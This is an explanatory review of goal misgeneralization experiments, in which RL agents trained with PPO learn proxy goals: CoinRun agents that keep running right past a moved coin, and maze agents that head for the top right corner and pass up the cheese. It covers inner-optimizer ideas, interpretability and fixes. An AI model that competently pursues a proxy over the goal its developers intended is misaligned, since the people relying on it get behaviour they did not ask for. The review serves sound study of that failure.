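# Which feature a trained agent's goal attaches to: evidence from small reinforcement learning experiments

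## How reward training can leave an agent's goal undecided

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. In the experiments that follow, the policy is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these parameters a little at a time.

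Designers pick a reward to stand for something they want. Suppose their intended goal is for a mouse in a maze to reach the cheese, so they give it 10 points when it does. If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" earn exactly the same points, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two the mouse learns. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training, or nearly the same, but leads to different behavior elsewhere. To find out which goal a given mouse has learned, researchers have to move the cheese and watch where the mouse goes, or inspect its neural network, which is harder.

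### What a training step does

Many of these agents learn by proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method. It plays the game for a while, estimates in which direction to shift the parameters, shifts them, and plays again. The usual estimate of that direction is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

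Here $N$ is the number of steps in the batch of play, $s_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gave to that action. The gradient term is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, measures how much better or worse things went than expected. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if things went better than expected, and less likely if they went worse.

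The expectation comes from a second part of the network. The actor chooses actions; the critic looks at the same observation and predicts how much reward is still to come. Training fits the critic by shrinking the squared gap between its prediction and the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, a procedure that *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) gives in formulas. The surprise at a single step is then

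$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The advantage adds up the surprises from step $t$ onwards, with shrinking weights. Suppose the critic predicts 6 points from the square next to the cheese, and the mouse steps onto the cheese, collects 10 and ends the episode. The surprise is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. That last step becomes more likely, and so, other things equal and to a lesser degree, do the steps that led up to it. PPO's own contribution is a brake: it clips the update so that training gains nothing by moving an action's probability more than, say, 20 per cent away from its old value in one round.

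The formula contains a whole picture, an action and a number, but no term for cheese or corners. When the advantage is positive, the update strengthens whatever computation in the network favoured that action given that picture. If part of that computation responded to the cheese and part to the corner, the update can strengthen both. Longer training may not settle which one the network follows. Once the mouse reaches the reward every time and the critic predicts this, the advantages shrink towards zero, and so do the updates. A network that already heads reliably for the corner would earn no more reward on the training mazes by learning about cheese.

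### The networks and the games

The agents in the game experiments use convolutional networks to process the images they see. Such a network applies small filters across the image, and each filter computes one number, called an activation, at every position. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel. Later layers apply further filters to the channels of earlier ones, so a channel deep in the network may respond to something as specific as a coin or a wall. Nobody assigns the channels these roles, which develop during training if they develop at all.

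Most of the games are adapted from Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on one set and be tested on another. Every game shows the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and offers 15 actions. Three of the games recur in this literature. In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left and must get past pits, saws and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Heist is a maze with keys, coloured locks and a gem behind the locks. By default, the agent sees one frame at a time and has no memory, so it has to identify whatever it pursues from the current image alone.

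Cobbe and colleagues built the suite because agents memorize their training levels. In almost every game, agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In a harsher test, agents trained on levels in a fixed order. They became competent on the first several, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

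Training on many levels prevents memorization, but it leaves unclear whether the agent's goal is an object or the object's location, because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, crates and enemies but always puts the coin at the far right. An agent could score perfectly on any number of new CoinRun levels by pursuing either the coin or the right-hand end, and its score could not be used to tell which. The coin's position would have to vary to distinguish the two goals.

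### Levels on which the two features part

The cheese and the corner make the smallest complete case.

| | Training mazes: cheese in the top right corner | Test mazes: cheese somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that seeks the object (cheese) | Goes to the corner, gets 10 | Goes to the cheese, gets 10 |
| Mouse that seeks the place (corner) | Goes to the corner, gets 10 | Goes to the corner, gets 0 unless the cheese lies on its way |

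In the training column, the two mice can make the same moves on every level. Only the test column has distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that, more generally, two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to find some solutions before others.

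The corner-seeking mouse still finds its way through a maze it has never seen, but it ends up in the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy in a new situation. A mouse that turned in circles would show a capability failure instead, because it would no longer be doing anything well. Shah and colleagues have one agent that shows both. It learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles skilfully and kept following the bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. The agent would usually have scored about 0 or 1 when stuck, and it scored much lower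 when it followed the wrong bot.

### Telling an agent from a device

Watching a mouse go to a corner is enough to judge that it is still competently pursuing something, but a general criterion is needed for other cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) takes one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's into a calculation. One can explain a system mechanically, by how its inputs produce its outputs, or by what it is trying to achieve, and one of these explanations usually works better. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is, mechanically, a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, but "it wants to win at Go" describes it very briefly. A thermostat is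 a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, heat" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did. Langosco and colleagues compute how probable it is under each kind of explanation:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R) \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

The left-hand sum is over rewards $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, the right-hand sum is over fixed rules $d$ that a device might be following, and $w$ is the weight of each candidate before any behaviour is observed. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$ for its trajectories there. The candidate goals can then be ranked by their weights after observing a trajectory $\tau$,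 since the weight of each $R$ is then proportional to $w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)$.

The comparison can separate agents from devices because there are far more possible device rules than goals. In the small gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, a device reacts to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives $4^{24}$ (more than $10^{14}$) deterministic rules, against four possible goals. Each rule therefore gets very little prior weight, and a path that runs straight to a target scores far better when it is treated as an agent's. Assuming any of the four goals does not improve the score of a path that wanders aimlessly.

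Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. The misfit in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a lower misfit means a better explanation.

| Path | Misfit as agent | Misfit as device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
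| Goal moved, path goes to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, mostly random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The calculation correctly classifies the path to the wrong place as an agent's and the wandering path, which imitates a policy that had memorized one route, as not an agent's. But the researchers scripted all of these paths instead of taking them from a trained network, and they made the misgeneralizing ones follow the shortest route to the old goal. The check is useful for showing that the calculation separates clear cases, but it provides no evidence about what reward training does.

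The calculation does not carry over to the games, as Langosco and colleagues say. On a grid, one can list every square as a possible goal. For an image-based game, nobody has a sensible list of all possible rewards or of weights for them, and the sums soon become too large to compute. One natural choice for $P(\tau\mid R)$ would require training a new agent for every candidate $R$. The division into agents and devices also fits poorly where several agents act at once. So in the games the researchers name a plausible proxy, check that the behaviour matches it, and concede that some other objective might match as well. A proxy like "keep going right" adds another difficulty because its description as a rule is barely longer than its description as a goal, much as with the thermostat. The evidence for reading it as a goal is everything the agent does along the way on levels it has never seen.

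Shah and colleagues drop the calculation and add a requirement that the agent be able to reach the intended goal in the new setting. They count it as able if a little further tuning would get it to do so. A mouse might run expertly to the corner of a maze but be unable to find its way to the middle without learning from scratch. Its goal has misgeneralized by the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

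### When a proxy should win

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because otherwise the agent will fail in a new setting without pursuing any goal. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test. Both conditions are easy to meet, since nearly every practical task requires diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. They don't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy, though, because that also depends on inductive bias.

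They expect the winning proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may rest on simpler features, or on features that the network is biased towards for some other reason. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the intended goal. Their analogy is evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who care about food and love. Density is the better basis for predictions because we can count how often a target appears in training. Simplicity is harder to use because it depends on the particular network. The usual evidence that a feature is simple for a network is that the network learned it, so the explanation is circular unless somebody measures simplicity in another way.

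### Goals in behaviour and goals in the network

So far "goal" has meant a pattern in what an agent does. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to desire it. Other writers use "goal" for something inside the agent. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider the case in which a trained network is itself an optimizer, searching for actions that score well by its own standard. They ask how that standard might differ from the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described the network's standard as "the actual objective that your model learns to try to follow internally".

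The behavioural claim is much weaker. A mouse that always ends up in the corner has the corner as its goal in this sense, whether its network contains a marker for the corner, a search procedure, or a set of reflexes that together move it up and to the right. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate an inner optimizer and that goal misgeneralization does not require one. Moving the cheese gives evidence about behaviour, but a claim about what the network represents needs experiments that examine the network's internals and change something in them.

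Researchers designed such tests before they had results. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where they differ, to see which ones the agent pursues and whether the network's size or biases affect the result. He also proposed the maze with cheese in the corner. In the same year, Matthew Barnett suggested a maze of keys and chests in which keys are scarce during training and plentiful afterwards. Hubinger suspected that these experiments might require a search procedure built into the agent's network. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reported the first runs and showed that ordinary networks trained with PPO were enough. When the coin in CoinRun was moved from its usual place, the agents mostly ignored it and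 kept running to the right.

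## CoinRun agents that run right instead of collecting the coin

In CoinRun, a player earns 10 points for touching the coin and nothing otherwise. A level ends when the player touches the coin, an enemy or a saw. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot.

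The agents still played well. They got past the obstacles, generally ran or jumped past the coin too, and continued to the end wall, where nothing ended the level. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents, and in their videos the agent also dodges the monsters, reaches the far end and has zero points when time runs out. Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure, which looks different, for a conference talk by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

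Running right is probably easy to learn because the game's view scrolls. The player stays in the centre of a picture that shows only part of the level, so the coin is out of sight for much of the way. Even an agent whose goal was the coin would have to run right until it came into view. The two goals can call for different moves only once the coin is on the screen, and in training they call for the same moves even then.

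### How few moved coins are enough

To test how stable the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They recorded goal misgeneralization when an agent went to the end of a test level without collecting the coin, and a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck on a training level. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of training levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

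When the coin is moved in 2 per cent of training levels, an agent that runs right earns only slightly less than one that seeks the coin. PPO's update rule suggests why this small difference can matter. Ordinary levels hardly change a competent agent, because the critic already predicts the reward. When the agent runs past a moved coin, the critic has predicted a high reward that never arrives, so the prediction error is large. A few such levels can therefore account for much of the remaining learning. Langosco and colleagues did not measure this effect, and 2 per cent is not a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents given ordinary training still did badly when the mix included mazes that distinguished seeking the cheese from going to its usual location.

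The earlier experiment scattered the coin across the whole level in a few cases. Shah and colleagues instead let it appear anywhere within a strip at the right-hand end, and varied the strip's width in both training and testing. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. This result is an average over 10 random seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent.

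These agents had never encountered a coin in the left four-fifths of a level during training, yet they collected coins placed there. They would have missed these coins if they had only learned where coins were likely to be, so the reward seems to have become attached to the coin as an object. The scrolling view makes this less surprising, because it gives little indication of how far along the level the player is. A coin a third of the way along looks much like one just short of the end.

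### Coins collected by luck

An agent that runs right and ignores coins will still sometimes hit one in its path, so its score on the test levels won't be zero. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a player would collect an invisible coin. An agent that ignores the coin should miss it as often as a player who can't see it. Their agents missed it less often, even those trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

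Unless the gap arose by chance, seeing the coin must have affected these agents' behavior, but the comparison doesn't show how. A weak pull towards coins would produce the gap, and so would a habit of jumping a little differently near one.

Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible but found no such gap. Their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Their agents were trained with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and had a memory. They also placed the coin differently, dropping it from a chosen point until it landed on something solid. The coin had at most a slight influence on the agents of Langosco and colleagues, and that influence may depend on details of the set-up.

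Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a cruder comparison. They wrote a script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It collected the coin on 55.50 per cent of levels, against 59.13 per cent for a normally trained agent. They attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. That is plausible, but this comparison can't confirm it, because the script differs from the agent in skill and also can't see the coin. Making the coin invisible to the trained agent avoids this problem, because the agent's skill stays the same.

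### Moved coins without reward

Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent that would find the moved coin without earning a reward for it. Their method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), first trains the agent on ordinary levels, which yields images of situations that did and did not earn reward. The agent then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and stores images from the first 50 steps without any reward information.

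ACE compares the new pictures with the old ones and produces two candidate reward functions. In CoinRun, one matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursues the average of the two. In the full version, a person chooses between two pictures, one that scores highly under each candidate. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, with the corresponding candidate as its reward. The researchers tested on 50,000 levels.

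| Player | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Agent trained in the ordinary way | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| ACE agent, one human choice | 71.70% |

In one CoinRun level, both trained agents jump over the coin, but the ACE agent turns back for it while the ordinary agent jumps up and down against the end wall.

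ACE still needs distinguishing levels. It explored 50 of them and then trained on more, all without the reward. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2023) relayed Armstrong's remark that half as many examples already gave good progress and that the company hoped to need none. Kahn also described 59 per cent as the previous best, but it is the score of the ordinary agent that the researchers trained for comparison.

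The evidence for ACE is thin. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it forms its two hypotheses, so nobody can reproduce the result from the paper alone. The paper also gives a single score for each agent, without reporting how much the score varies between training runs. The 2 per cent result and the result from the wider strip of coin positions are much better supported, and both rely on rewarded examples.

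### The wall or the direction

An agent that aims to run right and one that aims to reach the end wall behave the same way on an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues looked for evidence that would distinguish the two goals. They first compared the critic's reward predictions on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

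They also made attribution maps, which mark the pixels where a slight change would most alter the critic's prediction. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and occasionally highlighted enemies and saws. Whether an effect was positive or negative was hard to interpret, since saws sometimes appeared to raise the prediction, so the researchers used only the size of each effect. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. The work on Atari games raises general doubts about attribution maps, and the comparison of predictions is the stronger evidence here.

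To test the actor, the experiment used levels with an end wall that the player can walk through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept running right. In the run shown in detail, the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, but the agent kept running.

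So the critic's proxy was the end wall and the actor's was moving right, even though the actor learns from the difference between outcomes and the critic's predictions. The critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and the end wall is a good sign of that. The actor only has to pick the next move, and moving right was a good choice almost everywhere. Touching the coin ended every successful level, so in training the agent had no chance to go too far and was never penalized for failing to stop.

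Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The actor and the critic share convolutional layers, so they could use the same visual information differently. During testing, the networks are no longer updated and the critic does not affect which action the agent takes, so its predictions are an unreliable guide to what the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch between actor and critic could cause failures even if the critic had learned to value the right thing.

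### A coin detector in a normally trained network

A critic's value estimates can be unaffected by the coin even when the network detects it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a coin detector in a CoinRun network that they had trained on ordinary levels for about 2 billion steps. The network failed about one level in 200.

They collected a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and recorded the activations in the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the channels to a smaller number of combinations, here called features. For each feature, they looked at the patches of picture that activated it most and wrote a label by hand. The 16 labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle", "long left-facing wall" and "agent or enemy moving right". Some were less precise, such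 as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin feature also responded to a white square in the corner of the picture, which this version of the game uses to show that the player is moving right at full speed.

To see what the critic did with these features, they used a method called integrated gradients. Write $A(x)$ for the layer's activations on a picture $x$, and $F$ for the rest of the network, so that the critic's prediction is $V(x)=F(A(x))$. The attribution is

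$$A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The method turns the activations up gradually from zero to their actual values and credits each one with its share of the resulting change in the prediction. The shares add up to $V(x)-F(0)$, so nothing goes missing or gets counted twice.

Coins usually received positive credit and enemies negative credit. The prediction once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, was mistaken for a coin.

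The credit that a coin receives on ordinary levels is a poor guide to how the network will respond to a coin without a wall, which matters directly for the moved-coin experiments. Hilton and colleagues give the reason. Every ordinary level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the critic should raise its prediction by 2 per cent when the end comes into view. It could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its predictions would be about the same. In the first moved-coin runs, in 2021, this same network behaved like the others and ran on to the end unless it happened to bump into the coin.

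The stronger test is to remove a feature and see what changes. Hilton and colleagues changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received a chosen feature, which was nearly the same as switching off a single channel. They did this for saws and for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Failed on a saw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right | Other failures |
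|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly had the effect expected from its label. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last row for enemies moving right. The blindness was incomplete, though. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original network failed on them in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

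The experiment blinded the network to hazards but not to coins, so it shows that the agent's actions depend on recognizing hazards but provides no similar evidence for the coin. If the agent is simply running right, removing the coin feature should hardly affect its play on ordinary levels.

The pictures from this network's play also suggest why agents don't turn back. The player is always in the centre, and in ordinary levels the coin is always ahead, so coins never appeared in the left half of the picture. Once an agent runs past a moved coin, the coin is in that half. The early filters may still respond to it, but the later layers were never trained to act on a coin there.

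A later experiment looked for signs of the coin in the network's output. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an ordinarily trained agent request its next move from an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins. The first agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities indicated enough uncertainty, which the researchers measured in five ways. It rarely asked near the coin and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. If the network had registered a misplaced coin as unusual, the requests should have clustered around the coin.

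An anomaly detector on the activations of the network's second-to-last layer did better than the uncertainty measures, but only about as well as requesting help at random. Its requests showed no connection with the coin's appearance either. The researchers then trained a separate network, directly on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. Given the game image, this network called the expert on 11.4 per cent of occasions with a coin and never without one. Given only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, it called on 6.1 per cent of occasions with a coin and 13.4 per cent without, mostly near ledges.

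Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, but their results support only a weaker claim. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so asking for help near ledges was a good strategy that required no information about coins. The separate network could have learned this strategy even if the agent's internal state contained weak information about the coin. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from each layer's activations whether a coin is on the screen.

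The absence of the coin from the second-to-last layer's representation is also consistent with the coin detector that Hilton and colleagues found in the third layer of a different network. A network can detect the coin in an early layer and lose that information in later layers if neither the actor nor the critic uses it.

### Habit or goal

The permeable wall made "move right" a better description than "go to the wall", but it also strengthened the objection that the agent may have no goal at all. An agent that runs straight through the place where it had always found its reward doesn't seem to be trying to get anywhere. It may only have learned a habit of pressing right and jumping whenever something is in the way.

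The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes a policy, which a network's parameters encode, from a goal, which describes what the policy achieves. The post still predicts that training will favor simple goals, because they allow simple policies. If a policy constrains fewer of the parameters, a larger share of possible networks implement it, so training is more likely to find it. By this argument, an agent is more likely to learn "go to the end" than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post presents this argument as a guess and suggests experiments to test it.

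A commenter on the post thought that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than simplicity. CoinRun would fit that explanation too, because an agent has to reach the end of the level before it can touch its first coin, and once it gets there reliably, it has little more reward to gain by learning anything else. Both explanations would apply equally well if the agent had learned a habit rather than a goal.

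Langosco and colleagues can answer the objection from their definition. They use "goal" for any behaviour that optimizes something, which they say needn't mean reaching a particular state. An agent can be better or worse at getting as far right as possible, even though the task has no finishing point. To attribute a goal to an agent, Shah and colleagues require it to do nearly as well as possible at some nontrivial task. Getting to the end of an unfamiliar CoinRun level, past moving enemies, is such a task.

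A second reply to the habit view is that the agents do much more than press right. The blinded networks failed far more often, so the original network's moves depended on what it recognized. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues analysed, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. On one level that Armstrong and colleagues show, the ordinary agent stays on the left and never gets past the monsters. A fixed habit of pressing right would produce neither behavior. The habit view could still hold if these behaviors are further reflexes, each with its own trigger on the screen, and the CoinRun results don't exclude that.

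The two views make different predictions for a level where the player must first go left to reach the right-hand end. An agent that pursues the end should take the detour, while one with a habit of pressing right should push against the obstacle. These experiments moved the coin but still started the player on the left and ended the level on the right. Pressing right therefore still brought the agent closer to the end, as it had in training, so the agents' behaviour couldn't separate the two views. The forum post notes that starting the player somewhere other than the left edge, or ending the level somewhere other than the right edge, might separate them. A maze provides the detours, because a mouse often has to move down or left before it can reach the top right corner.

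## When a maze agent goes to the cheese and when to the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version of Procgen's Maze game in which the cheese always lay in the top right corner. The agent controls a mouse that starts in the bottom left, and each maze has exactly one route between any two squares. When the researchers moved the cheese to random places, the trained agent still went to the top right corner.

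An agent with only a habit of pressing up and right would have got stuck in dead ends. This agent got through, so it had learned to find its way to a place. At least for mazes, this answers part of the objection to the CoinRun results that the agent had learned only a habit of moving in one direction.

### Loosening the link between cheese and corner

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed randomly in a square region in the top right, between 1 and 16 squares wide. They tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The wider the training region, the better the agents did, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

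They published the results as a curve, without giving the numbers in the text. In a later forum discussion, a commenter guessed that the agent trained on a region 15 squares wide would get the cheese in more than 95 per cent of test mazes. A researcher who had studied these agents approved of the guess but had also found a few videos in which that agent missed the cheese. A region that wide is hardly a restriction, because the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 and the region completely covers many of them.

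The way the reward works may explain why location stays useful for so long. A region of 5 by 5 squares contains about 15 open ones, so an agent that went to the corner square and stopped would often miss the cheese. It has to respond to the cheese for the last few steps. But an agent that heads for the top right and turns to the cheese only when close can still earn the full reward on every training maze. It may sometimes enter the region by the wrong branch and have to turn back, but the discount factor in these runs was 0.999, so 20 wasted steps reduce the reward's value by only about 2 per cent. Training therefore puts little pressure on the agent to look for the cheese from the start.

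In CoinRun, agents learned to collect coins everywhere even when the coin's position in training varied only within the last 20 per cent of the level. The 5-by-5 region also spans 20 per cent of each side of the largest mazes, yet the agent trained on it still misses the cheese in many test mazes. The difference may arise because CoinRun's view scrolls, while the maze agent sees the whole maze at every step and can always tell where the top right is.

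### Mazes that force a choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the agent trained on the 5-by-5 region. In some test mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top right instead. They wanted to know whether features of the maze predicted where it would go.

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top right corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two is its goal. The researchers therefore looked for a decision square, where the mouse has to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner.

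They drew 10,000 mazes at random and let the agent play each one once. They dropped the mazes without a decision square. They also dropped those with the cheese inside the 5-by-5 region, because these resemble the training mazes and the cheese would probably be only a few steps from the decision square. That left 5,239 mazes. The agent got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, far more often than the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner.

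To predict the outcome, they used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

$$P(\text{gets the cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}$$

The $x$ values are distances in the maze and the $b$ values are coefficients fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means that a greater distance makes the agent less likely to go to the cheese. The fitting procedure penalizes large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of distances that don't help the prediction towards zero. The researchers fitted the formula on 80 per cent of the mazes, checked its predictions on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

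There were 11 candidate measurements. Ten were distances, either along the path or in a straight line, between pairs of landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner. The last was the position of the cheese on the game grid. Six of the measurements, each used alone, predicted more accurately than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4 per cent of the time. All six were distances from the cheese to something else, and all had negative coefficients. The most accurate was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5-by-5 region, at 77.5 per cent. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help on its own, whether measured along the path or in a straight line.

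Three measurements survived further checks, and together they reached 82.4 per cent.

| Distance | Accuracy when used alone | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Predicting the mouse's choice from the three distances gives nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. The mouse is more likely to go for cheese near the corner, where cheese used to be, even though it has to leave the route to the corner to reach the cheese in every maze in the sample.

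These numbers are harder to interpret because the regression predicts whether the agent got the cheese by the end of the episode, and the agent's moves are partly random. A longer path gives it more chances to stray after choosing the branch that leads to the cheese. The "no cheese" outcome also includes mazes where the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze that the researchers examined closely, it settled well below the top right region. They wrote on the forum that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions.

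### Path length and straight-line distance

Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's behaviour even when the regression included path length (third row of the table). Mini and colleagues stressed this result most.

Suppose two mazes have the cheese on the same square, so its distance from the corner is the same in both. In the first maze, the decision square is 8 steps from the cheese along a straight corridor. In the second, the mouse must go 4 squares left, 2 down and 2 right to reach the cheese. That is also 8 steps, but the cheese is only 2 squares down and 2 to the left of the decision square, behind a wall, so the straight-line distance is about 2.8.

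An agent that cares only about how soon it gets the reward should value the two pieces of cheese equally. With a discount factor of 0.999, 10 points 8 steps away are worth 9.92 in either maze. But the regression predicts that the mouse will go for the cheese more often in the second maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. The mouse sees the whole maze from the start, so it doesn't need to come near the cheese to see it.

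The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. Path length and straight-line distance are correlated at 0.886, so few mazes can separate their effects. A reader of the first write-up warned that when measurements are this closely related, even the sign of a coefficient can mislead. In response, the researchers calculated variance inflation factors, which measure how much the overlap between predictors increases the uncertainty of each coefficient. A value above 4 is a common warning sign. In the three-distance regression, the two distances from the decision square each have a factor of about 4.65, which makes their standard errors roughly twice as large as they would be without the overlap.

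The researchers also refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, using all six predictive distances. Only the three in the table always kept the negative sign they had when used alone. (The paper prints a positive coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese in this regression. This is evidently a misprint, since the forum version has the same number with a minus sign.) The result therefore does not depend on one lucky split, but the splits all reuse the same mazes, so they cannot show whether the effect would appear in new ones.

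New samples are a better test, and they gave mixed results. The researchers reported on the forum that in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving the straight-line distance to the cheese out of the regression did not reduce accuracy. In the first batch, it had reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in each test set of roughly 1,050. Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression for the agents trained on regions from 3 to 15 squares wide, with about 550 mazes each. Path length and the distance from cheese to corner had negative coefficients for all 13 agents. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one. Several of the negative coefficients were tiny.

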